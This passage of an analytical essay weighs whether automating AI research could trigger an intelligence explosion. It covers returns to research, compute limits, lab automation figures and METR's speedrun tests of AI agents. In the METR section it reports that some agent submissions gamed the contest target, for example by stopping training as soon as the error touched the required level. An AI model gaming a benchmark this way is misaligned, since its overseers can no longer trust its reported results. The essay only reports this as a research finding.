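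The paper also contains a way to check the result without surveys. From an older study of how developers can trade training compute for running costs, Cunningham and colleagues infer that one index point has the same effect as running 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. If a company divides its budget sensibly, the effect on total research effort is this figure multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI. For total research effort to rise by 15 percent per point, that share would have to be at least about half. No company publishes this share, but OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Without a starting figure, we can infer little about the current level, but the increase suggests that the response of research effort to capability is changing quickly.

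A METR note by two of the paper's authors calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. It says the link from capability to faster algorithmic progress is the most uncertain part, and that a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

### How quickly ideas get harder to find

If AI systems eventually do all the research, the return to research will mainly determine whether progress accelerates. Several teams have tried to estimate that return from past data.

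Eth and Davidson explain the threshold with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so after two months the same computers can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and the doubling after that, at eighteen papers, takes four researchers four and a half months. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and each later doubling is faster. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last.

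They then turn to Epoch AI's estimates, which Ege Erdil and colleagues published in 2024. These studies generally measured research effort by the number of researchers in a field.

| Field | Central estimate of the return to research |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using data) | 1.6 |
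| Boolean satisfiability (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 |

The 5th to 95th percentile range for image recognition was 0.8 to 2.4. None of the five is a direct estimate for language models, although Epoch's preliminary work suggested that the return for language models was at least as high as for image recognition.

Eth and Davidson estimate a higher present return for AI software, about 1 to 4. They argue that the measurements leave out improvements made after initial training and new abilities, each of which could double the return. They then lower their estimate to between 0.5 and 2 for a project with fixed hardware, because past researchers had more computing power every year, which may explain some of their success. The measurements support a value near 1, but the adjustments in both directions are judgements, and they are large enough to determine whether the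 return is above or below 1.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made newer estimates for three areas of AI research in 2025. Chan and colleagues report that the central values ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, but only one of the three 90 percent intervals lay entirely above 1. Using averages of these results (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01), they calculate that after full automation, each doubling of efficiency would take about 76 percent as long as the last. If the first doubling took four and a half months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

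A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. That is hard to believe if researchers sometimes duplicate one another's work, which is why Ord takes λ to be at most 1. Computing power grew along with the number of researchers, so the estimate probably includes gains that came from chips rather than people. If we keep the same return but set λ to 1, the tenfold speed-up takes nearly two years. If the extra chips also inflated the return, the speed-up takes longer or never happens. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this bias but also list reasons why the true return could be higher. For example, even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one brilliant one, so making AI systems more intelligent could add more than the same investment in extra copies.

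The speedrun is a small test of how fast ideas get harder to find. METR (2026) interviewed two of the speedrun's most prolific contributors and asked a language model to estimate the work behind every record. From early 2025 onwards, each 1 percent improvement took about 16 hours of work, or $2,500 at $150 an hour, and this stayed roughly constant while the training time fell by half. Taken literally, these estimates imply that β is close to zero and the return to research is very large.

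METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and the estimates of working time are rough. Before 2025, a 1 percent improvement cost only about $200, because contestants could copy techniques that other researchers had already developed. An original change took about eight times as much effort as a copied one. Improvement therefore became much more expensive once contestants ran low on existing ideas, and then its cost stayed about the same for over a year. A single rate of return to research can't describe both periods. Even Epoch's estimates, which cover many years, may mix copied ideas with new ones.

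A return below 1 could still allow fast progress for a while. Eth and Davidson calculate that with a return of 0.7, software efficiency that first doubled in a month would rise about thirtyfold in under a year before slowing further. They think AI now improves at roughly that rate, counting gains from better hardware and higher spending. Even in the case they call a fizzle, then, a company whose systems can already do AI research could match today's pace for a year without new chips.

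### Experiments need compute

Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model. If AI suddenly supplied a million extra researchers, most might have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given size, but whether a company can then run more experiments depends on how large they have to be. Imagine a company with enough compute for 900 experiments, each using 1 percent as much as its largest training run. Its algorithms then become ten times as efficient. If experiments of the same size remain informative, each now needs a tenth as much compute and the company can run 9,000. But suppose it uses the new algorithms to train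 a model that would previously have needed ten times as much compute as the old one, and an experiment has to be 1 percent of that size to reveal anything useful. Each experiment then needs as much compute as before, and the company can still run only 900.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to measure how easily AI companies can substitute researchers for experimental compute, using changes in the relative prices of the two. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Nobody outside the companies knows whether experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues conclude from Whitfill and Wu's study that, if they must, the limited data suggest better software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion.

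Defenders have several replies:

- Researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much compute.
- More thinking can make each experiment more valuable. Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to find bugs before a run starts, choose more promising ideas, and stop a run as soon as its result is clear.
- Some research needs little compute, such as work on prompts and scaffolds.
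- If compute were scarce and researchers plentiful, the field might turn to kinds of AI that need less training.

The replies make it unlikely that a shortage of compute would stop progress at once, but they are weaker evidence that progress would keep accelerating. Extrapolation works well for prediction error, which follows a smooth curve, but Gundlach and colleagues expect some valuable inventions to look useless in small experiments. Careful planning can save most of the compute that researchers now waste, but that saving can be made only once. Scaffolds can improve only a limited amount without a better model inside them, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed model illustrates.

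The two speedrun contributors whom METR interviewed had each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records, and one said that ideas were the bottleneck. We should expect both when a full training run takes less than two minutes. At the frontier, a final run can take three months or more, which also limits how often developers can add a new model to the research. Eth and Davidson suggest that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A thirtyfold gain, for example, could make a run three times shorter and still leave a tenfold gain for a better model, though each round would then bring a smaller improvement.

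Checking results may become a bottleneck too. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says self-improvement might fizzle out because developers can't expand good enough feedback and evaluation quickly enough. Extra AI researchers would then produce more claims of progress than anyone could verify.

### Measuring what survives each cycle

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines these losses in a single measure. Epidemiologists track the average number of people each patient infects, because an epidemic grows only while that number is above 1. Burtsev's reproduction number for AI works in a similar way:

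reproduction number = share of the gain that survives × potential gain in research productivity ÷ increase in difficulty

Suppose a small improvement in AI makes research 10 percent more productive but also makes the next improvement 8 percent harder to find. If the whole gain reached the next generation of models, the ratio of gain to added difficulty would be 1.25. But if reviewers, failed tests and a shortage of chips block 40 percent of the gain, the ratio is 0.75, and the effects of the improvement shrink with each cycle. A company could raise the ratio above the threshold of 1 just by getting better at using the ideas its AI systems already produce.

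In Burtsev's basic model, buying more compute or hiring more people speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. Progress can therefore be very fast while the number is below 1, and a company whose number has just passed 1 may notice nothing unusual. The length of each cycle also limits the acceleration. If the number is 1.5 and improvements take six months to reach the next model, their effects can grow at most 1.5-fold every six months, however much research the company does in between.

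The model also bears on foom. Suppose that two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7, so neither could sustain acceleration alone. If each also gains 0.4 from the other's published papers, shared software and former employees, the number for the pair is 1.1. The leaks that Hanson expects would then keep either laboratory from getting far ahead while making AI as a whole accelerate.

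Burtsev doesn't measure any of these quantities, and the paper's scenarios are illustrations, not forecasts. The paper's threshold is closely related to Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, so it isn't independent evidence that an explosion is likely.

### How much room is left

Acceleration also has to last long enough to matter. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* puts the room for improvement in software at about 13 orders of magnitude. Nobody can measure this directly, but a comparison with the human brain suggests there is a lot of room. Eth and Davidson expect developers to train the first fully automated AI researchers with orders of magnitude more computation than a brain performs by adulthood. Since brains learn as much as they do with less computation, much more efficient training must be possible.

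The brain is good evidence for the first few orders of magnitude of possible efficiency gains. It isn't evidence of how much more efficient than a brain the best software could be, so most of an estimate like 13 orders of magnitude has to rest on judgement. It also doesn't show that anyone could find such software by improving today's neural networks.

Progress would stop accelerating before it reached the limit. In Burtsev's simplest model, improvements get steadily harder to find as the remaining distance shrinks. If the reproduction number starts at 2 and the gain in productivity from each improvement stays the same, the number falls to 1 halfway to the limit. With 13 orders of magnitude available, that would allow six and a half orders of accelerating progress, or about a three-million-fold improvement. If the number starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 after a sixth of the distance, which is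 about a 150-fold improvement. A system that barely passes the threshold today could therefore be near the end of its acceleration even if the limit is very far away.

Davidson and Thomas Houlden combined the initial speed-up, the return to research and the distance to the limits in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They guess there is about a 60 percent chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that they would compress more than ten. The first outcome would be a large shock, but three years of recent progress falls far short of 13 orders of magnitude. Their paper draws heavily on the same Epoch research as Eth and Davidson's, so the two are not independent evidence.

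### What the laboratories report

AI companies already use their models throughout their own research. Anthropic says AI systems wrote more than 80 percent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also says AI completed 26 percent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from about 1 percent roughly half a year earlier. Chan and colleagues cite both figures as signs that automation is moving quickly. Both figures are self-reported, and the second relies on ratings made by Anthropic's own models.

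The share of the work that AI does is only a loose guide to how much it speeds up research. If AI took over 26 percent of the work and people needed as long as before for the rest, research would be at most 1.35 times as fast. The effect could be larger, since AI also helps people with the other 74 percent, or smaller, if AI mostly takes over tasks that weren't holding anyone up. The amount of code written is an even looser guide. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but nobody knows how many of those lines led to better models.

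Evidence about judgement is more relevant to whether AI could choose its own next technique. In an Anthropic test, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the company's 2025 models. But METR notes that only four of the 18 people Anthropic asked thought the same model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its scaffold.

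In September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

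Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents independently on research questions from two unpublished papers. Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a success rate, but they fit the pattern in the companies' reports, in which AI carries out research much better than it decides what is worth doing or judges whether the results are good.

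### Agents in the speedrun

METR used the NanoGPT speedrun to compare what AI agents and people achieve with the same amount of money. Agents usually beat people on small budgets, because they work quickly and know many standard tricks, but then they stop finding improvements. METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which people would achieve just as much as the agent. With larger budgets, people would achieve more.

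Each agent started from a March 2026 record of about 86 seconds of training time and could spend up to $10,000 over five days on its own running costs and on experiments with 32 chips. METR then retested the claimed improvements, because training times vary by chance. The apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 was noise. Opus 4.8 cut the training time by about 1.5 percent, with a horizon of $3,300, and GPT-5.5 cut it by about 1 percent, with a horizon of $2,300. METR values all the human work on the speedrun at about $250,000.

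The horizons depend on the assumed cost of human work. If a 1 percent improvement costs people $1,000 instead of $2,500, the two horizons fall to $120 and $160. If it costs $10,000, they rise to $14,400 and $9,400. Whatever the assumed cost, the improvements are no larger than one or two typical human contributions.

The contest's maintainer judged about 70 percent of the agents' ideas good enough to adopt, but these accounted for only 50 to 60 percent of the speed-up. The best idea was GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads its data, which it found by studying where the time went in its training logs. Most of the others adjusted settings. The maintainer called them "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would help less with other models. Some merely exploited the contest's target, for instance by ending training as soon as the error touched the required level.

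This is a problem for the idea that millions of copies would replace each exhausted technique with a new one. Even if an agent does better than a person with $1,000, running a second copy wouldn't double the gain, because it would look for the same kinds of improvement as the first and find most of them gone. A million copies of a researcher who only adjusts settings would find the best settings very quickly and then stop. People worked more slowly, but they kept finding new kinds of improvement, and the cost of a further 1 percent gain barely rose.

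METR's setup may have put the agents at a disadvantage. The agents ran many wasteful experiments, which made up 70 to 90 percent of most agents' costs, and the starting record already contained some improvements by AI. METR also tested agents working alone, and an agent that contributes little that way might still make a skilled person much faster. As The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out, the study left out Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which are all newer than the models it tested.

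Newer agents might only have longer horizons, which would make them cheaper assistants. The more important change would be for their returns to diminish no faster than people's. Spending more on agents would then never become a worse investment than spending more on people, so there would be no horizon. METR notes that if this happened across all of frontier AI research, that research would count as automated under many definitions.

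## Do gains in AI research spread to other abilities?

The agents in METR's speedrun improved one thing, the time it takes to train a small language model. If AI companies automate all their research and the pace keeps rising, their systems would certainly get better at the skills that AI research uses. For an intelligence explosion, they would also have to get much better at most other things, such as running a company, treating patients or judging which of two policies will work. The breadth assumption, applied to automated research, is that gains in AI research also raise most other abilities from about human level to far beyond it.

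### Chalmers's two capacities

Many people doubt that there is a single thing called intelligence, so Chalmers also states his argument without that assumption. He uses G for the capacity that amplifies itself and H for another capacity that people care about. In his example, G is programming ability and H is a particular kind of reasoning. If G explodes and H rises with it, H explodes too.

This argument requires a much stronger link from G to itself than from G to H. A 10 percent rise in G has to bring at least a 10 percent rise in the ability to create G, but for every level of H, there only has to be some level of G that guarantees it. If a hundredfold rise in H takes a thousandfold rise in G, and G grows 10 percent a generation, the explosion takes 73 generations instead of the 49 needed for a hundredfold rise in G.

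A link can be too weak to matter, though. Suppose H starts at 1 and goes up by 1 each time G rises tenfold. This satisfies Chalmers's condition, because H passes every level if G grows forever. But for H to rise a hundredfold, G would have to grow by 99 orders of magnitude, which would take nearly 2,400 generations. If software can improve by only 13 orders of magnitude, as Forethought guesses, H stops at 14.

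Chalmers expects the link to be stronger for some abilities than for others. He finds it more plausible for doing science than for being happy, and expects intelligence to correlate more with calculation than with wisdom. He also warns that abilities that go together in humans may not go together in artificial systems. Someone who can do research mathematics can usually also plan a trip or notice that a customer is annoyed, but a program that proves theorems may be able to do neither. He answers that the link only has to hold for one type of system that designers can keep building.

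### Hanson's "betterness"

In 2011, Hanson mocked the idea that gains in AI research would spread to other abilities. He imagined someone who discovers a general theory of "betterness", uses it to improve himself and the theory, and can soon make everything around him better. Hanson argued that hardly anyone would worry about a betterness explosion, because "better" covers many separate qualities. He thinks "intelligence" is nearly as loose, a summary of how well a mind does at many different tasks. He allowed that there could be a theory of intelligence, but doubted that it would give its discoverer much power.

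Mental tasks share some of their parts, even when their results have almost nothing in common, as with a better bridge and a better joke. Most of these tasks involve remembering, comparing options and learning from mistakes, so a change that improves one of these parts can help with many tasks. The transformer was such a change, because it reduced the computation needed to predict every kind of text.

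Hanson's objection still counts against the idea that such changes are all an AI system needs, because even a very good general learner needs examples of contracts to learn about them.

### Competence as accumulated detail

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in terms of architecture and content. A mind's architecture is its basic design, and its content is the many small, separate things it knows and can do. Hanson thinks content matters far more. He argues that few people would move to a new city with better roads, subways and pipes than New York, because New York's value lies mostly in what has accumulated there. He thinks minds are similar, with so many interdependent parts that nobody could redesign the whole at once.

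Lenat had drawn a similar lesson from Eurisko, that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they had so little knowledge. In his next project, Cyc, he set out to enter everyday knowledge by hand until the program had enough to read and ask questions on its own. Yudkowsky saw Cyc's disappointing results as mild evidence against Hanson's view. Hanson replied that Cyc might not have enough knowledge yet.

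Yudkowsky's main reply was that even if content matters, Hanson still has to show that there are no "master tricks" for acquiring it faster. The scientific method was such a trick, since it helped people accumulate knowledge in every field where they applied it. Hanson fell back on his view that most innovation consists of many small gains.

Language models have since given each of them some support. A simple training method absorbed far more detail than Lenat's team could ever have typed in, as Yudkowsky would expect of a master trick. But the models needed an enormous amount of detail to become useful, and people had spent centuries writing it down. AlphaGo Zero needed no human games because it could generate its own with a perfect simulator. Both systems learned from a plentiful source of detail, and better learning algorithms don't supply one for abilities that lack it.

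AI systems can share what they have learned more easily than Yudkowsky expected. He thought this would be very hard because each system would store its knowledge in its own form, but through distillation, a model can learn from another model's written reasoning. An AI developer may therefore have to collect detailed knowledge of a profession only once. That makes broad gains in ability easier, although distillation could also help rival projects catch up if they can train on the system's answers.

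Yudkowsky also doubted that a research ability could develop alone. Human abilities come from many specialised systems in the brain working together, so he argued that an AI with a human-like ability in biological research would need a design general enough for other fields. He compared an AI with just one human-like ability to a world economy that can make toasters but not light bulbs. He made an exception for programs such as the chess machine Deep Blue, which matched people by working very differently.

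Whether gains spread therefore depends partly on whether AI research needs the human way of working. Choosing a research direction probably draws on broad understanding. But most of the speedrun agents' improvements came from adjusting settings, which a program can do quickly and nonstop without understanding much else. If enough of AI research is like that, a system could become very good at it while remaining mediocre at other things.

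### A loop that needs only research skills

Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility by splitting capability into narrow capability, which helps find better algorithms, and broad capability, which raises economic output. Better algorithms can improve both, but only narrow capability feeds back into research. The condition for accelerating efficiency is still a feedback exponent above 1, and it doesn't depend on broad capability.

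Broad capability accelerates only under a further condition. Let *p* be the pass-through, the percentage by which broad capability rises when algorithmic efficiency, A, rises by 1 percent. The condition is:

feedback exponent + (d log *p* / d log A) > 1

The added term is the percentage by which the pass-through changes when efficiency rises by 1 percent. If it is zero, broad capability accelerates whenever efficiency does. If it is negative, each gain in efficiency does less for broad capability than the last, so broad capability accelerates only if the research loop is strong enough to make up for that.

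The formula holds because broad capability grows at efficiency's growth rate multiplied by *p*. When efficiency rises by 1 percent, the percentage change in its growth rate is the feedback exponent minus 1, and the percentage change in *p* is the added term. Broad growth speeds up only if these two changes sum to more than zero.

With a feedback exponent of 1.2, efficiency grows about 15 percent faster each time it doubles. Broad capability keeps accelerating as long as the pass-through falls by less than about 13 percent with each doubling of efficiency. If the pass-through is 0.5 during the first doubling, that doubling multiplies broad capability by about 1.4.

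| Fall in pass-through with each doubling of efficiency | Does broad capability accelerate? | Rise in broad capability after ten doublings | Largest possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 32-fold | No limit |
| 10% | Yes, slightly | 9.6-fold | 32-fold |
| 20% | No | 4.7-fold | 5.7-fold |

*The feedback exponent is 1.2 in every row, and ten doublings raise efficiency 1,024-fold.*

In the middle row, broad capability accelerates but never rises more than 32-fold. Each doubling of efficiency adds less to broad capability than the one before, but the doublings speed up enough that monthly growth increases until the gains run out. An acceleration in broad capability therefore doesn't guarantee that it will rise very far. In the last row, efficiency explodes but everything else rises only moderately as a result.

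Cunningham and colleagues say the pass-through might fall if making models larger is enough for them to surpass people at optimising algorithms but not at other practical work, where data could be the constraint. They find this plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation tasks.

They also say that dividing capabilities cleanly into these two kinds is a strong simplification. A narrow acceleration would probably include most work that is easy to check, such as much of mathematics and programming in general. They imagine a world in which AI solves famous mathematical problems and computational chemistry leads to new materials, while progress stays slow in messier fields. They consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration in all fields.

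### Narrow measures that explode alone

A narrow explosion could be hard to recognise, because the measures people watch might show no limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that one measure of an AI system can grow to infinity while another, covering more kinds of work, levels off. The narrow measure would go to infinity when the system had effectively solved the problems in its field.

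Ord's example is the time a system can work before it makes a mistake, which we can measure in tasks. If a system goes from failing once in 100 tasks to failing once in a million, it can work 10,000 times as long between mistakes, but the share of tasks it gets right rises by less than one percentage point, from 99 to 99.9999 percent. If the time between mistakes became infinite, that share would only reach 100 percent.

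These two scales measure the same ability, so the example doesn't by itself show that anything is missing. The gain may be valuable for long projects, but improvement can naturally end once the system does one set of tasks perfectly, and the system might be no better at any other task. Changing the scale can't reveal a weakness in an ability that nobody tested.

METR's time horizon can be misread this way because it resembles a time between failures. An infinite horizon would mean that a system could perfectly complete the kinds of computer tasks in METR's tests, however long they took. Ord notes that the same system might still be poor at learning on the job, learning from few examples or being creative. Another system might also do far harder computer tasks, or the same ones with much less compute.

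The problem also applies to efficiency, the quantity that most models of automated research use. Unlimited efficiency would be equivalent to unlimited compute, which would solve many problems, but Ord doubts that it would solve all of them with today's designs and training. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, and performance may plateau on other tasks. In that case, even a true singularity in efficiency would not guarantee a system more capable than people at everything.

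### How far abilities have risen together

The record of language models is the best reason to expect a high pass-through. Epoch's index of benchmark results is useful only because systems that do well on some tests tend to do well on others. Because the index has stayed roughly linear in the logarithm of compute, Cunningham and colleagues guess that the added term is about zero for capability as a whole. There are no direct estimates.

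This guess is about the overall score on a set of tests, which is not the same as broad capability. Every benchmark needs some way to mark the answers, so test sets tend to leave out the work that is hardest to mark. The guess also depends on better algorithms affecting capability in the same way as more compute does. Gundlach and colleagues found that some algorithms help much more at large scale, which casts doubt on that assumption.

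Another reason for caution is that test scores can show a common factor even if there is no common ability. Researchers who study human intelligence have long argued about *g*, a common factor behind people's scores on many different tests. Chalmers mentions both the case for it and the claim that it is an artefact. If each test drew on a random half of 1,000 independent skills, any two tests would share about 250 of their 500 skills. Their scores would have a correlation of about 0.5, even though improving one skill would not improve any other. An analyst would find a strong general factor, but there would be no single ability to improve.

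AI scores in different subjects may also rise together because companies have been buying more compute, text and practice tasks for many subjects at the same time. Scores in law and programming would then rise together even if progress in programming did nothing for law. A research loop that ran on its own would focus on subjects where it could measure results, so scores in other subjects might stop keeping up.

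The pattern is at least partly real. Training on a wide range of text produces many abilities at once, and some reinforcement learning on mathematics has improved scores in other subjects. But the correlations don't show how much a gain found by an automated researcher, working towards its own targets, would improve work outside those targets.

Models perform much better at some kinds of work than others, even within AI research. According to AI companies' system cards, recent models generally beat people at optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but solve few complex debugging problems. Both are technical tasks done on a computer, so strength in one part of programming has not reliably carried over even to closely related parts.

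Evidence on research judgement is more mixed. Chenglei Si and colleagues (2025) found that reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with people's. Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra (2026) studied attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in both taste and execution. The two results may be compatible, since an idea can impress reviewers and still fail when somebody tries it.

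The widest gap is between technical work and the rest of the economy. Technical workers in METR's survey reported large gains from AI, but the executives who had mostly seen no effect on their firms expected it to raise productivity by an average of only 1.4 percent over the next three years. The comparison is rough, because the workers estimated gains on their own tasks while the executives forecast gains for whole firms. Some of the gap is also due to delay or poor measurement, since firms take years to adopt new tools, and a survey by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggests that consumers get much more value from chatbots than AI companies' revenue shows. Even so, these figures don't show broad economic gains keeping pace with gains in programming.

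### Could a narrow researcher design broad successors?

Defenders can accept all of these gaps and still expect a broad explosion because, as Chalmers allows, a narrow designer could create systems with other abilities. For example, skill at design probably doesn't make a system happy, but it may well come with the ability to create happy systems. Those systems could be offshoots that take no part in the research loop.

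This is a strong reply, because the designers of today's AI already build systems that learn abilities the designers lack. DeepMind's researchers could not have beaten Lee Sedol at Go, but the program they built learned to play well enough to do so. No engineer at a language-model company can answer as many questions about law, medicine and history as the company's model can.

Cunningham and colleagues describe how the same thing might happen with automated research. While trying to improve its benchmark scores, a narrow system might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps updating its weights while people use it. Such an algorithm would help with almost any kind of work, so a narrow acceleration could quickly become a broad one. They also think it plausible that automated researchers would remain better at steady, measurable progress than at breakthroughs of this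 kind. The dispute over Yudkowsky's master tricks is relevant here, because one discovery about learning might matter more than any number of gains in speed.

Even an excellent design needs data to learn from. Suppose a model needs 100,000 examples to learn to negotiate a certain kind of contract, and law firms have records of only 2,000. A new design that needs a fiftieth as many examples could learn the task from those records. But if nobody recorded the negotiations, no design can learn from them. Much skilled work relies on information that people can't put into words and information that depends on context, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* mentions that training data often lacks both.

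An automated researcher that tries a thousand designs for a better manager also needs a test to show which one manages best. A quick test is easy to mark but may reward the wrong things, as self-set problems did for Bailey and colleagues. A good test might require each candidate to run a real business for a year. The researcher could run many of these trials in parallel, but each would still take a year. A better researcher could learn more from each trial and need fewer of them, but it would wait just as long for the first results.

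This constraint is weaker than it sounds when the goal is human-level ability. People learn most jobs in a few years from little experience, so learning that efficiently is possible. A system that did so would need no more time on the job than a person does, and its developer could copy what it learned to every other system. Companies could also place systems in thousands of workplaces at once. A research loop that found such a learner could, within a few years, produce systems that do most jobs about as well as people.

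Going far beyond human level is harder. A better learner can find patterns in a profession's records that everyone has missed, but those records cover only what its members have tried. At some point the learner needs results that nobody has produced yet, such as how patients respond to a new drug or voters to a new policy. In mathematics and programming, a system can generate new results by itself and check them within seconds, but in medicine or politics it has to wait for other people and may need their permission.

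The data could come from the use of AI itself. Cunningham and colleagues include this among their economic feedback loops, since economic growth generates both data and the money to pay for it. Broad capability could keep improving this way for a long time. But the loop would run only as fast as businesses adopt AI and see the results, which is far slower than an automated researcher could rewrite an algorithm.

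Better simulators could remove some of the delay. An AI system that was good at programming and chemistry might predict molecular behavior accurately enough to replace many laboratory tests. Medicine would then gain from a narrow explosion sooner than politics would. Researchers would still need real measurements to find each simulator's errors.
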